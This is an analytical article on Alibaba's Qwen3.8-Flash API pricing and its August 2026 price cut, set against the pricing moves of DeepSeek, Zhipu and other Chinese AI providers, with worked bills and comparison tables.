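# Qwen3.8-Flash API pricing and price competition among Chinese AI providers

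## What Alibaba charges for Qwen3.8-Flash and how the bill is calculated

Qwen3.8-Flash is a large language model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released on the evening of 26 August 2026. Alibaba initially charged developers 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 3 yuan per million tokens of output, according to 紫牛新闻's *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026). At noon Beijing time the next day, it cut these prices to 0.8 yuan and 2.7 yuan. 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *阿里云：对Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价进行下调* (2026) both report the cut, but neither gives a reason for it.

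Soon after launch, Alibaba cut the price of Qwen3.8-Flash by 20% for input and 10% for output. 紫牛新闻 had already put the earlier price at two thirds of what Alibaba's rival DeepSeek charged for its own Flash model in off-peak hours. A cut so soon may suggest that Chinese AI providers are in a price war. How strongly it suggests this depends first on what the two percentages include, because a customer's bill also depends on a third price, for repeated input, and on how many tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers.

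### The model on sale

Alibaba's Flash models are its cheap, fast line, below the mid-range Plus and flagship Max lines. Qwen3.8-Flash reads text, images and video and writes text, and a single request can hold up to a million tokens. It is a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks run for each token, so about 6 billion of its 125 billion main parameters are active at a time.

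Qwen3.8-Flash is the official hosted version, built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a million-token context by default and built-in tools, according to Qwen's model card as reproduced in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next*. The downloadable Flash-Next handles 262,144 tokens natively and needs an extension technique to reach a million, according to the copy of the card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*. Launch coverage confused the two products. The headline in 紫牛新闻 says Alibaba released and open-sourced Qwen3.8-Flash, but the article names the published weights as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, also says the Qwen team open-sourced Flash-Next, and describes it as an early preview of the architecture for the coming Qwen4 generation.

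Alibaba's prices of 0.8 and 2.7 yuan apply only to the hosted model. Flash-Next has open weights, meaning Alibaba has published its parameters for download, so other companies can run it on their own machines and set their own prices.

### The terms on the bill

Developers use Qwen3.8-Flash through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests, which Alibaba charges for. Alibaba's cloud division runs the API on its Model Studio platform (百炼 in Chinese). Providers bill by the token (词元 in official Chinese), the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.

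The input price applies to everything the developer's software sends: instructions, documents, images, and usually the earlier turns of the conversation, since the software normally has to resend these with each request. The output price applies to everything the model generates, including its chain of thought, the reasoning tokens it writes before it replies. Alibaba Cloud labels the output column "Chain of thought + answer" in its general price list, *Model inference pricing*, and bills reasoning tokens at the full output rate.

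Reasoning can account for a good part of the bill. Alibaba Cloud's model page, *qwen3.8-flash*, lists a maximum chain of thought of 262,144 tokens, twice the limit for the previous Flash model. A request that used all of it would cost 0.71 yuan for reasoning alone, about as much as sending 885,000 tokens of fresh input. Few requests will come near that limit, but Flash-Next reasons unless the developer switches reasoning off. Unsloth, citing the model card, notes that it also keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, which lengthens the input of every later turn.

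Cached input is text that Alibaba has recently processed and stored. When a new request starts with the same text, the platform can reuse the stored computation, which providers call a cache hit, and the customer pays 0.1 yuan per million tokens for that text instead of 0.8. Implicit caching happens automatically but is not guaranteed. With explicit caching, the developer asks Alibaba to store a passage and pays 1.25 yuan per million tokens to create the entry, then 0.1 yuan per million each time a request reuses it. Sending a passage twice costs 1.35 yuan per million tokens with explicit caching and 1.60 yuan without any caching, so explicit caching saves money from the second use.

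All of these are list prices, before promotions, vouchers or negotiated discounts. Alibaba Cloud refers customers to its console for current promotions. New customers in the Beijing region get a million free tokens, valid for 90 days. Alibaba also halves the price of batch jobs, which it processes when capacity allows instead of at once, but customers cannot combine this discount with the one for cached input. Batch processing of Qwen3.8-Flash is available only in Beijing. The list price is the same at every hour, while DeepSeek charges more during peak hours.

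### Regions, scopes and dollars

Alibaba sells the model from six locations at two sets of prices. The prices below are from Alibaba Cloud as of 3 November 2026, in yuan per million tokens.

| Where and under what scope | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Global scope (Frankfurt, Tokyo, Virginia, Hong Kong) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| International scope (Singapore) | 1.094 | 3.427 | 0.117 |
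| EU, US and Hong Kong scopes | 1.094 | 3.427 | 0.117 |

A deployment scope determines where computing may take place. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, dated February 2026, defines the Global scope as having its access point and data storage in Virginia, with Alibaba scheduling the computing anywhere in the world. The company has since added other access points. Alibaba Cloud documentation updated in April defines the International scope as having its access point and storage in Singapore, with computing anywhere except the Chinese mainland. Judging by their names, the EU, US and Hong Kong scopes each keep computing within one territory.

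A customer in Virginia can therefore buy the same model at either price. The more expensive option costs 37% more for input and 27% more for output, and in return Alibaba limits where it runs the request. The Global scope doesn't exclude the Chinese mainland, so Alibaba can presumably use its machines there. A company whose lawyers object to that can't realistically buy at the Beijing price.

The yuan prices in the more expensive rows have odd decimals because they were converted from dollars. At about 7.29 yuan to the dollar, they equal $0.15 for input, $0.47 for output and $0.016 for cached input. Two price trackers list the same dollar prices. CloudPrice's *Qwen3.8 Flash* has all three, and modelcompare.dev's *Qwen3.8 Flash* has the input and output prices and names Alibaba as their source. The Global scope is cheaper. Concentrate, a reseller in modelcompare.dev's table, charges $0.113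 for input and $0.382 for output, which equals 0.8 and 2.7 yuan at roughly 7.1 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the launch price of 1 yuan for input and 3 yuan for output was about $0.14 and $0.42.

Alibaba's own dollar price on launch night is less certain, but it was probably $0.16 for input and $0.47 for output. CloudPrice still lists one provider at those prices. Alibaba also generally charges 125% of the input price to create an explicit cache entry, and in Singapore that charge is 1.458 yuan, or $0.20, which is exactly 125% of $0.16. If those were the launch prices, the cut of 27 August lowered prices mainly in China and the Global scope, while customers in the more expensive scopes got about 6% off input and nothing off output.

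Alibaba almost certainly charged 0.1 yuan for cached input from launch and kept that price when it cut the others. Neither of the two reports on the cut gives the launch price of cached input, but it can be worked out with the same arithmetic. 界面新闻's *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026) listed cached input at 0.1 yuan at 13:05 on 27 August, an hour after the cut. Under Alibaba's rule, a hit on an explicit cache costs 10% of the input price. With input at 0.8 yuan, a hit should cost 0.08 yuan and creating an entry 1 yuan. Alibaba instead charges 0.1 and 1.25 yuan, which match an input price of 1 yuan. CloudPrice likewise lists cached input at $0.016 whether fresh input costs $0.16 or $0.15.

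### A worked bill

Take a company that uses the model to answer questions about a product manual. It sends 1,000 requests in a day, each with 10,000 tokens of input. Of these, 8,000 are the same instructions and manual pages every time and hit the cache; the other 2,000 are new. The model generates 1,000 tokens per request, 700 of them reasoning and 300 the answer. With the prices in yuan per million tokens and the quantities in millions, the bill is

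bill = (input price × new input) + (cached price × cached input) + (output price × output).

| Item | Tokens | At the launch price | At the reduced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2 million | 2.00 yuan | 1.60 yuan |
| Cached input | 8 million | 0.80 yuan | 0.80 yuan |
| Output, including reasoning | 1 million | 3.00 yuan | 2.70 yuan |
| Total | | 5.80 yuan | 5.10 yuan |

(The very first request pays full price for the manual, which adds less than a hundredth of a yuan.)

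The company saves 12%, well below the 20% that the cut in the input price might suggest. Without any cache hits, its bill would have fallen by 18%, from 13.00 to 10.70 yuan. The cut saves 0.2 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.3 yuan per million tokens of output, but nothing on cached input, so customers who resend the most context benefit least. These are typically customers who run agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and reread their earlier context at each step.

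Reasoning accounts for 1.89 yuan of the 5.10, more than all the new input. The same day's work in Singapore would cost 6.55 yuan.

### Cheaper than what?

The flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, costs 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output in Beijing, which is 15 times and 13 times the reduced Flash prices. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) gives the flagship's price as $2.00 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $6.00 for output. The day of manual questions would therefore cost $12.00 on Max, compared with about $0.90 on Flash, if both models used the same number of tokens. This assumption favors Max, which generated more tokens than its rivals in independent tests, according to the same article.

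However, flagship models normally cost more than budget ones, so the gap is weak evidence of whether prices are falling. Alibaba's earlier Flash models, all still on sale, are a better comparison, and Qwen3.8-Flash looks less favorable against them. The table gives input and output prices in Beijing, in yuan per million tokens, from Alibaba Cloud's price list on 27 November 2026. Each column covers a range of input lengths for a single request.

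| Model (dated version) | Up to 32K | 32K to 128K | 128K to 256K | 256K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash (July 2025) | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 6 | 1.2 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash (February 2026) | 0.2 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 | 0.8 / 8 | 1.2 / 12 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash (April 2026) | 1.2 / 7.2 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 4.8 / 28.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash (July 2026) | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 1.2 / 4.8 |
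| Qwen3.8-Flash (August 2026) | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 |

For requests of up to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-Flash costs four times as much for input as Qwen3.7-Flash, which Alibaba released six weeks earlier, and more than three times as much for output. Between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, it costs a third more for input and an eighth more for output. Above 256,000 tokens, it costs a third less for input and 44% less for output. The manual questions, at 10,000 tokens each, would cost 1.52 yuan on Qwen3.7-Flash with automatic caching, compared with 5.10 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash.

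The older models use tiered pricing, in which the length of a request's input sets the rate for every token in it. On Qwen3.7-Flash, 32,000 tokens of input cost 0.0064 yuan, while 33,000 cost 0.0198 yuan, about three times as much. Qwen3.8-Flash has a single rate up to a million tokens, which suits long documents and agents whose context keeps growing but is poor value for short chats.

Caching could make Qwen3.8-Flash cheaper than Qwen3.7-Flash for an agent that works in the middle range of input lengths and resends nearly everything. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-flash* lists an automatic cache hit at 20% of the input price, the same proportion that Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-flash* gives for the 2025 model. In the middle range, a hit therefore costs 0.12 yuan on Qwen3.7-Flash, compared with 0.1 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash. Explicit caching removes that advantage, because it lowers the price of a hit on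 Qwen3.7-Flash to 0.06 yuan.

The Flash tier has also become more expensive outside China. Qwen Cloud's *Qwen3.5-Flash* lists that model at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, while Qwen3.8-Flash now costs $0.15 and $0.47.

The Flash tier's per-token price has gone up and down, with no overall decline. Qwen3.6-Flash was far more expensive than the models before it. Alibaba reversed most of that increase with Qwen3.7-Flash, then reversed part of the cut with Qwen3.8-Flash on all but the longest requests. The price has therefore fallen steeply since April but risen since July.

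If Qwen's own tests are a fair guide, a given level of ability has become cheaper. The 紫牛新闻 report describes Qwen3.8-Flash as performing close to Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from the tier above, and in Unsloth's copy of the model card, Flash-Next beats Qwen3.7-Plus on every language benchmark in the table. The margins range from 91.7 against 90.3 on graduate-level science questions to 55.7 against 27.6 on a test of professional tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus has a list price of 2 yuan for input and 8 for output on requests of up to 256,000 tokens. A 20% "limited-time" discount, already running on 8 September and still running on 27 November, lowers those prices to 1.6 and 6.4. Qwen3.8-Flash costs half the discounted price for input and 42% of it for output. A customer who needed the Plus model in July can now pay much less, but a customer who found Qwen3.7-Flash good enough saves nothing by switching, except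 on very long inputs.

Alibaba seems to be steering new customers towards Qwen3.8-Flash. The 8 September version of Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* listed a million free tokens for every Flash model in Beijing. By 27 November, it listed them only for Qwen3.8-Flash.

The price of Qwen3.8-Flash has not changed since the cut. In Beijing it was 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 for output on 8 September, 3 November and 27 November. By 27 November, Alibaba Cloud had listed its first Qwen4 model, Qwen4-Max, at 10 yuan for input and 30 for output, below the 12 and 36 it still charged for Qwen3.8-Max. The Beijing list had no Qwen4 Flash model, and Qwen3.8-Flash remained the newest in its tier.

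## How Chinese providers have changed prices since 2024

Alibaba has changed the price of Qwen3.8-Flash only once, the day after launch. Competitors' prices that week are part of the evidence on whether Alibaba was reacting to them. Those competitors had been changing their prices for more than two years, sometimes raising them.

The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, started charging 1 yuan per million input tokens for its DeepSeek-V2 model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices within a week, according to 钛媒体's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, an overview published on 2 November 2026. They probably did so because they feared losing developers to DeepSeek, since the computing costs of all three companies are unlikely to have fallen in the same week.

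Prices kept falling in 2025. In February, Baidu announced that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would be free from April. In March, it launched Ernie 4.5 with an API price one hundredth that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had priced far above its other models. On 26 February, DeepSeek began charging half the standard price for its V3 model and a quarter for its reasoning model, R1, between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek周末半价优惠，梁文锋再次出招！* (2026).

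### Cuts and increases in the first half of 2026

DeepSeek also started the next round of cuts. In April 2026 it released previews of two V4 models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, and by May it was selling V4-Pro at a quarter of the list price as a temporary promotion. On 22 May it announced that it would keep this price permanently after the promotion ended on 31 May. 金融界 lists the permanent prices as 3 yuan for input, 6 for output and 0.025 for cached input, which means the original list prices were 12, 24 and 0.1 yuan.

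Jiang (2026) writes in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that this 75% cut triggered a price war and forced ByteDance and Tencent to follow. But customers were already paying the promotional price, so their bills did not fall on 1 June. The announcement mattered because developers could now plan around that price, and competitors could no longer wait for it to expire.

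In the same month, Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%, though the typical cut for a customer may have been much smaller. In June, providers cut the prices of several general-purpose chat models by more than 90%. Both figures come from 钛媒体.

Other companies were raising prices. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, did so three times in 2026, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the aim was to return to normal commercial value. In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the most expensive Chinese model, at 100 yuan per million output tokens. That was nearly 17 times the 6 yuan DeepSeek was still charging for V4-Pro output.

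According to 钛媒体, the market had split by tier, with cheap models still getting cheaper while flagships became more expensive. The average price across the market nearly doubled in that half-year, which is consistent with this account. But prices in the cheap tier did not fall consistently. Alibaba's Flash price rose sharply in April, fell in July and rose again in August for most requests, and DeepSeek was about to raise the price of its cheap model too.

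### DeepSeek's peak prices

On 29 June, DeepSeek emailed its API customers that it would double the price of its V4 models from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time each day. V4-Pro output would cost 12 yuan in those hours and stay at 6 yuan at other times, according to Jiang, whose newspaper saw the email. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the scheme to electricity pricing and gave mid-July as the expected launch date, together with the official version of V4.

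DeepSeek released the official versions later than that, V4-Flash on 31 July and V4-Pro on 12 August, both at the old prices. On 13 August it announced new prices, effective 17 August, that went well beyond the June plan. The table shows them in yuan per million tokens. The old and new prices are from 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), and TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) has the same new prices in English. The June column doubles the old prices, as DeepSeek had said it would.

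| | Until 16 August | Peak price planned in June | Off-peak from 17 August | Peak from 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| V4-Flash, input | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| V4-Pro, input | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 12 | 13.5 | 27 |

Under DeepSeek's June plan, customers could avoid the price increase by moving work to off-peak hours. In August, DeepSeek raised off-peak prices too, by 50% for input and 125% for output on both models. Its off-peak prices for output and cached input were then higher than the peak prices it had planned in June.

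V4-Pro customers who relied on the cache fared worst, because the price of cached input rose sixfold off-peak and twelvefold at peak. DeepSeek had called its May price permanent, but it lasted eleven weeks. At peak, V4-Pro output cost more than the 24 yuan DeepSeek originally charged before cutting the price.

DeepSeek (2026) said in its English post on X about the change that off-peak rates were 50% lower than peak rates, which would allow more flexible scheduling. That was accurate, but a reader who didn't know the old prices could have thought DeepSeek was announcing a discount.

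DeepSeek's stated reasons explain only part of the increase. In June it told customers that it wanted to distribute resources better and make the service more stable. In August it again said that it wanted developers to move work out of busy hours, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek-V4系列今日起价格上涨* (2026). Shifting demand is a good reason to charge more at 10 a.m. than at 10 p.m., but it doesn't explain why output at 10 p.m. costs more than twice as much as before.

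北京商报 saw the increase as a move upmarket, with higher prices for a stronger model. It also quotes Wang Chao, founder of the think tank 文渊智库, who had expected DeepSeek's prices to multiply or at least reach the level of other Chinese models. He thought the official release would bring heavier use, and that a higher price was one way to protect service quality. His lower forecast was close, since DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro was 9 yuan for input and 27 for output, while Zhipu was charging roughly 8 and 28 for its flagship, GLM-5.3, at the end of August. The Zhipu figures are inferred from the price of its Flash model, which 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) puts at a tenth of the flagship's.

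The peak hours originally applied every day. On 23 August, six days after the increase, DeepSeek began charging off-peak prices all day on Saturdays and Sundays, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek API计费调整 周末统一按低谷时段价格计费* (2026) reported the evening before. This cut peak hours from 49 to 35 a week. On 8 September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which matches the Beijing hours in the June email. On 20 September, DeepSeek added that off-peak prices also apply on Chinese public holidays and on the weekend days that people in China work to make up for holidays, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek摊牌了，中秋国庆十天全半价* (2026).

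Customers abroad can benefit from the schedule. In New York in September, the peak ran from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., so an ordinary American working day was entirely off-peak. In Berlin, the peak covered the morning from 8 a.m. to noon.

### Two launches on one evening

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August, nine days after DeepSeek's price increase. Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash the same evening. Its list prices per million tokens were 0.8 yuan for input, 2.8 for output and 0.23 for cached input, and Zhipu halved all three for a limited time. The table compares the offers in the same units, using the promotional prices from 爱范儿's *DeepSeek的斩杀线一夜被斩杀，便宜大碗才是真旗舰* (2026).

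| Offer | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 3 | 9 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash at launch | 1 | 3 | 0.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash from noon on 27 August | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, promotion | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.115 |

Alibaba's launch price was exactly two thirds of DeepSeek's off-peak price and one third of its peak price, for both input and output. In its launch text, Alibaba Cloud said the price was as low as a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

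Alibaba may not have based its prices of one yuan and three yuan on DeepSeek's. Both are round numbers, and, as 爱范儿 pointed out, they are exactly one twelfth of what Alibaba charges for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba could have started from that ratio and noticed afterwards that its prices were a convenient fraction of DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's price increase made the advertisement possible. Before 17 August, V4-Flash cost 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output at any hour. Alibaba's launch price would have been the same for input and 50% higher for output.

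The advertised fraction also leaves out cached input, which matters a good deal for agents. Alibaba charged the same as DeepSeek for it at peak and twice as much off-peak. Zhipu had been testing its model anonymously as Ox Alpha since 20 August, and 93% of the input on the coding platform OpenCode came from the cache, according to 爱范儿. At that share, a million input tokens would have cost an average of 0.163 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash at the launch price, compared with 0.152 yuan on V4-Flash off-peak. Alibaba's cut lowered the Qwen3.8-Flash average to 0.149 yuan.

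Zhipu's pricing seems a more likely reason for the cut. On the evening of 26 August, Alibaba charged more than Zhipu's list price for both input and output. By noon the next day, it charged the same for input and 0.1 yuan less for output.

The uneven cuts fit this explanation well. Alibaba lowered its input price by 20%, from 1 yuan to 0.8, and its output price by 10%, from 3 yuan to 2.7. That was just enough to match Zhipu on input and slightly undercut it on output. If Alibaba had only wanted to be cheaper, it could have cut both prices by the same percentage. It didn't change its cached input price, which was already less than half of Zhipu's list price.

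Zhipu's promotion complicates this explanation. On 27 August, Zhipu's promotional price was half of Alibaba's new price for input and about half for output. If Alibaba was responding to Zhipu, it matched Zhipu's list price rather than the promotional one, so it was not trying to be the cheapest that week. That might still be sensible, since list prices remain in comparison tables after a promotion ends.

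Alibaba's notice of the cut, as 第一财经 reported it, gave no conclusive reason for it. In the launch text, Alibaba Cloud credited the low price to a new architecture that had made the model much cheaper to run. This may explain how Alibaba could afford 1 and 3 yuan, but not why it cut the price when it did, since the architecture was the same before the cut. Alibaba might have planned the cut in advance for publicity, or set the launch price before its sales staff had finished their work. The timing and the numbers fairly strongly suggest that Alibaba was responding to Zhipu, but this is still an inference.

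News coverage continued to compare the model's price with DeepSeek's. On the afternoon after the cut, 财联社's *不再卷低价，“量大管饱”才是大模型新的“分水岭”* (2026) described the new price as less than a third of DeepSeek's peak-hour price. The article also argued that a low price is valuable to companies only if the provider can keep supplying the service reliably at that price.

### Prices since September

DeepSeek cut prices next, replacing V4-Flash with V4.1 Flash at noon on 10 September. The new model's off-peak prices were 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input, and its peak prices were double. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, puts the reduction for cached input at 60%. The input price fell by a third and the output price by only 11%.

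凤凰网 described the off-peak prices as almost a return to those before the August increase. The input and cached input prices matched the earlier ones exactly, but output still cost 4 yuan, twice the price in early August, and the peak surcharge remained.

DeepSeek (2026) attributed this cut to its new architecture, which it said let it serve more users at lower cost. It also announced that from 14 September it would send requests for V4-Pro to V4.1 Flash, and charge the Flash price for them, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. V4-Pro customers would then pay 4 yuan for off-peak output instead of 13.5 yuan, but they could no longer buy V4-Pro itself from DeepSeek. DeepSeek said that V4.1 Flash was better than V4-Pro in every respect that mattered, including performance and speed.

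Alibaba kept charging 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 yuan for output from September through November, although DeepSeek's cut had narrowed Alibaba's advantage on off-peak input from 47% to 20%. For cached input, DeepSeek now charged a fifth of Alibaba's price off-peak. Alibaba's decision to hold its prices makes it less likely that it automatically follows its competitors. However, it was still cheaper for uncached input and for output. Its output price was about two thirds of DeepSeek's off-peak price and one third of its peak price, so Alibaba could have kept using its launch-night comparison for output.

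In the second half of October, StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, iFlytek and Moonshot released or open-sourced models within ten days of each other. Only Moonshot lowered its price, according to 钛媒体. The other four, including DeepSeek with an updated V4.1 Flash, kept their previous models' prices.

MiniMax's new model, M3.1 Flash, costs 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price. MiniMax kept these prices from its previous generation, so the match is not evidence that it was reacting to DeepSeek in October. With Qwen3.8-Flash, by contrast, Alibaba changed its price within a day of its rival's launch.

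Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 13 yuan for input and 68 for output, about a third less than K3 cost in July. A faster version costs twice as much. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further rather than starting from scratch, so it probably needs about as much computing per token as K3, which suggests the price cut came from more efficient serving or a smaller margin. 钛媒体 interprets the new price as an attempt to make the model more accessible while keeping it in the premium range. Its output still costs 25 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash's.

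Alibaba has since listed its top-tier model, Qwen4-Max, at a sixth less than Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the most recent of these list prices in yuan per million tokens. It leaves out ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Hy4.

| Model | Price as of | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 27 November | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, before promotion | 27 August | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 2 November | 1 | 4 |
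| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 2 November | 2 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2 November | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen4-Max | 27 November | 10 | 30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 November | 13 | 68 |

Outside DeepSeek's peak hours, the Flash models now have similar prices, from 0.8 to 1 yuan for input and from 2.7 to 4 yuan for output. The two more expensive models cost at least ten times as much for input.

Journalists have disagreed about whether the price war is still going on. 刘 wrote in a September headline that it was continuing, while 钛媒体 argued in November that it was over, and that providers now compete on what a customer pays for a finished task. October looks calmer than the weeks in May 2024 when one cut set off three more, but it is only one month. Four months earlier, providers had been cutting some prices by more than 90%, and in August barely half a day separated two launches and a price cut. The next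 cheap model from a large provider, perhaps a Qwen4 Flash, will be a better test than October of whether the price war has ended.

### Discounts, volumes and costs

List prices can be a poor guide to what customers pay, although anyone can check them and companies have to tell customers about any change. During Zhipu's promotion, every token cost half the list price, and in the week before it, developers could use the same model for free. When V4.1 Flash came out, Tencent offered a two-week promotion on the model in its own coding tools. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, which neither side has much reason to publish.

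The average price DeepSeek receives depends on when customers use its models. If they used V4.1 Flash evenly throughout an ordinary week, 21% of their tokens would fall in peak hours and output would cost an average of 4.83 yuan per million tokens. Customers who use it only during peak hours pay 8 yuan. DeepSeek introduced peak pricing because demand is uneven, so the true average is presumably well above 4.83 yuan, but only DeepSeek has the data to calculate it. In October, DeepSeek lowered customers' bills without changing its prices by updating V4.1 Flash to use fewer tokens.

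A price announcement doesn't show whether the provider makes money. DeepSeek and Alibaba both attributed their low prices to cheaper architectures, which may be true, but neither published its cost per million tokens alongside the price. Alibaba's price of 2.7 yuan per million tokens could therefore be above or below its cost.

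## The same job billed at Chinese and US prices

Which provider is cheapest depends on the job. Each provider charges separate prices for new input, cached input and output, and in late August 2026 none had the lowest price for all three. Alibaba charged less than DeepSeek for new input and output, but outside peak hours DeepSeek charged half as much as Alibaba for cached input. To compare providers, a customer has to multiply each price by the number of tokens billed at that price and add up the results. OpenAI tells its customers to calculate their charges the same way.

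### An agent job at late-August prices

The example job is an agent run that reads a million tokens of input, 90% of it from the cache, and generates 50,000 tokens of output. A 90% cache share is realistic for agents because each request repeats the text of all the earlier ones. If an agent adds the same amount of new text each time, only a tenth of its tenth request is new. Over a run of n requests, new text makes up 2/(n + 1) of the total input, which is 10% when n is 19. A 19-request run that reads a million tokens would add about 5,300 tokens per request and end with a request of 100,000 tokens. On the same pattern, longer runs have higher cache shares, reaching 98% after 99 requests.

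On Qwen3.8-Flash, the 100,000 new tokens cost 0.08 yuan, the 900,000 cached tokens 0.09 yuan and the output 0.135 yuan, for a total of 0.305 yuan. The table gives the bill for this job at each provider's late-August prices, as listed by Alibaba Cloud, 北京商报 and 智东西. It also covers a job with no cached input and one with 98% cached input and only 20,000 tokens of output. Each job has a million input tokens, and all bills are in yuan.

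| Offer | Nothing cached, 50,000 output | 90% cached, 50,000 output | 98% cached, 20,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, until 16 August | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak from 17 August | 1.73 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak from 17 August | 3.45 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash at launch | 1.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash from noon on 27 August | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
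| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, promotion | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

On the 90% job, Qwen3.8-Flash costs 27% less than DeepSeek's model off-peak and 64% less at peak. It also costs 29% less than GLM-5.3-Flash at list price. Nearly all of that difference comes from cached input, for which Zhipu's list price is more than twice Alibaba's. The two companies charge almost the same for new input and output, so with nothing cached, the cost of the job differs by no more than 0.01 yuan between their models.

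Zhipu's promotion made GLM-5.3-Flash the cheapest of the offers available on 27 August for all three jobs. Zhipu was also waiving its fee for storing cached text, according to 智东西, so customers could face an extra charge once the waiver ends.

With 98% of the input cached, the job costs 0.168 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash and 0.169 yuan on V4-Flash at off-peak prices. Alibaba charged 0.7 yuan less than DeepSeek's off-peak price per million tokens of new input and 1.8 yuan less per million tokens of output, but 0.05 yuan more per million tokens of cached input. DeepSeek was therefore cheaper off-peak only if a job used more than 14 cached tokens for every new input token plus 36 for every output token. Few jobs other than long agent runs would use such a high proportion of cached input.

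Agent work was much cheaper at DeepSeek's earlier prices than at Alibaba's reduced price. Until 16 August, the 90% job cost 0.22 yuan on V4-Flash. Qwen3.8-Flash at its reduced price would have cost 40% more for that job and more than twice as much for the 98% job.

Alibaba has since lost most of its advantage on agent jobs. At the off-peak prices DeepSeek introduced with V4.1 Flash in September, the 90% job costs 0.32 yuan, 4% more than on Qwen3.8-Flash, and the 98% job costs 0.12 yuan, 29% less. DeepSeek is now cheaper off-peak when a job's cached tokens exceed 2.5 times its new input tokens plus about 16 times its output tokens, as they will for many agents. At peak prices, Qwen3.8-Flash is still cheaper for both jobs.

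### One third of DeepSeek's price

Alibaba said at launch that Qwen3.8-Flash cost two thirds as much as DeepSeek's V4-Flash off-peak and one third as much at peak, according to 紫牛新闻. Neither fraction holds for cached input, so a customer paid a third of DeepSeek's price only if the job ran at peak and used no cached input.

At the launch price, the 90% job cost 40% of DeepSeek's peak bill and 81% of its off-peak bill. The 98% job cost 53% of the peak bill and 5% more than the off-peak bill.

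After the cut, 财联社 described the price as less than a third of DeepSeek's peak price. This was true of new input (27%) and output (30%). For a job with 50,000 tokens of output per million of input, Qwen3.8-Flash also cost less than a third as much as V4-Flash at peak, as long as no more than about 80% of the input came from the cache. When 90% came from the cache, it cost 36% as much. Developers who tested Zhipu's model on OpenCode that month had a cache share of 93%, so Qwen3.8-Flash probably cost more than a third as much for coding agents.

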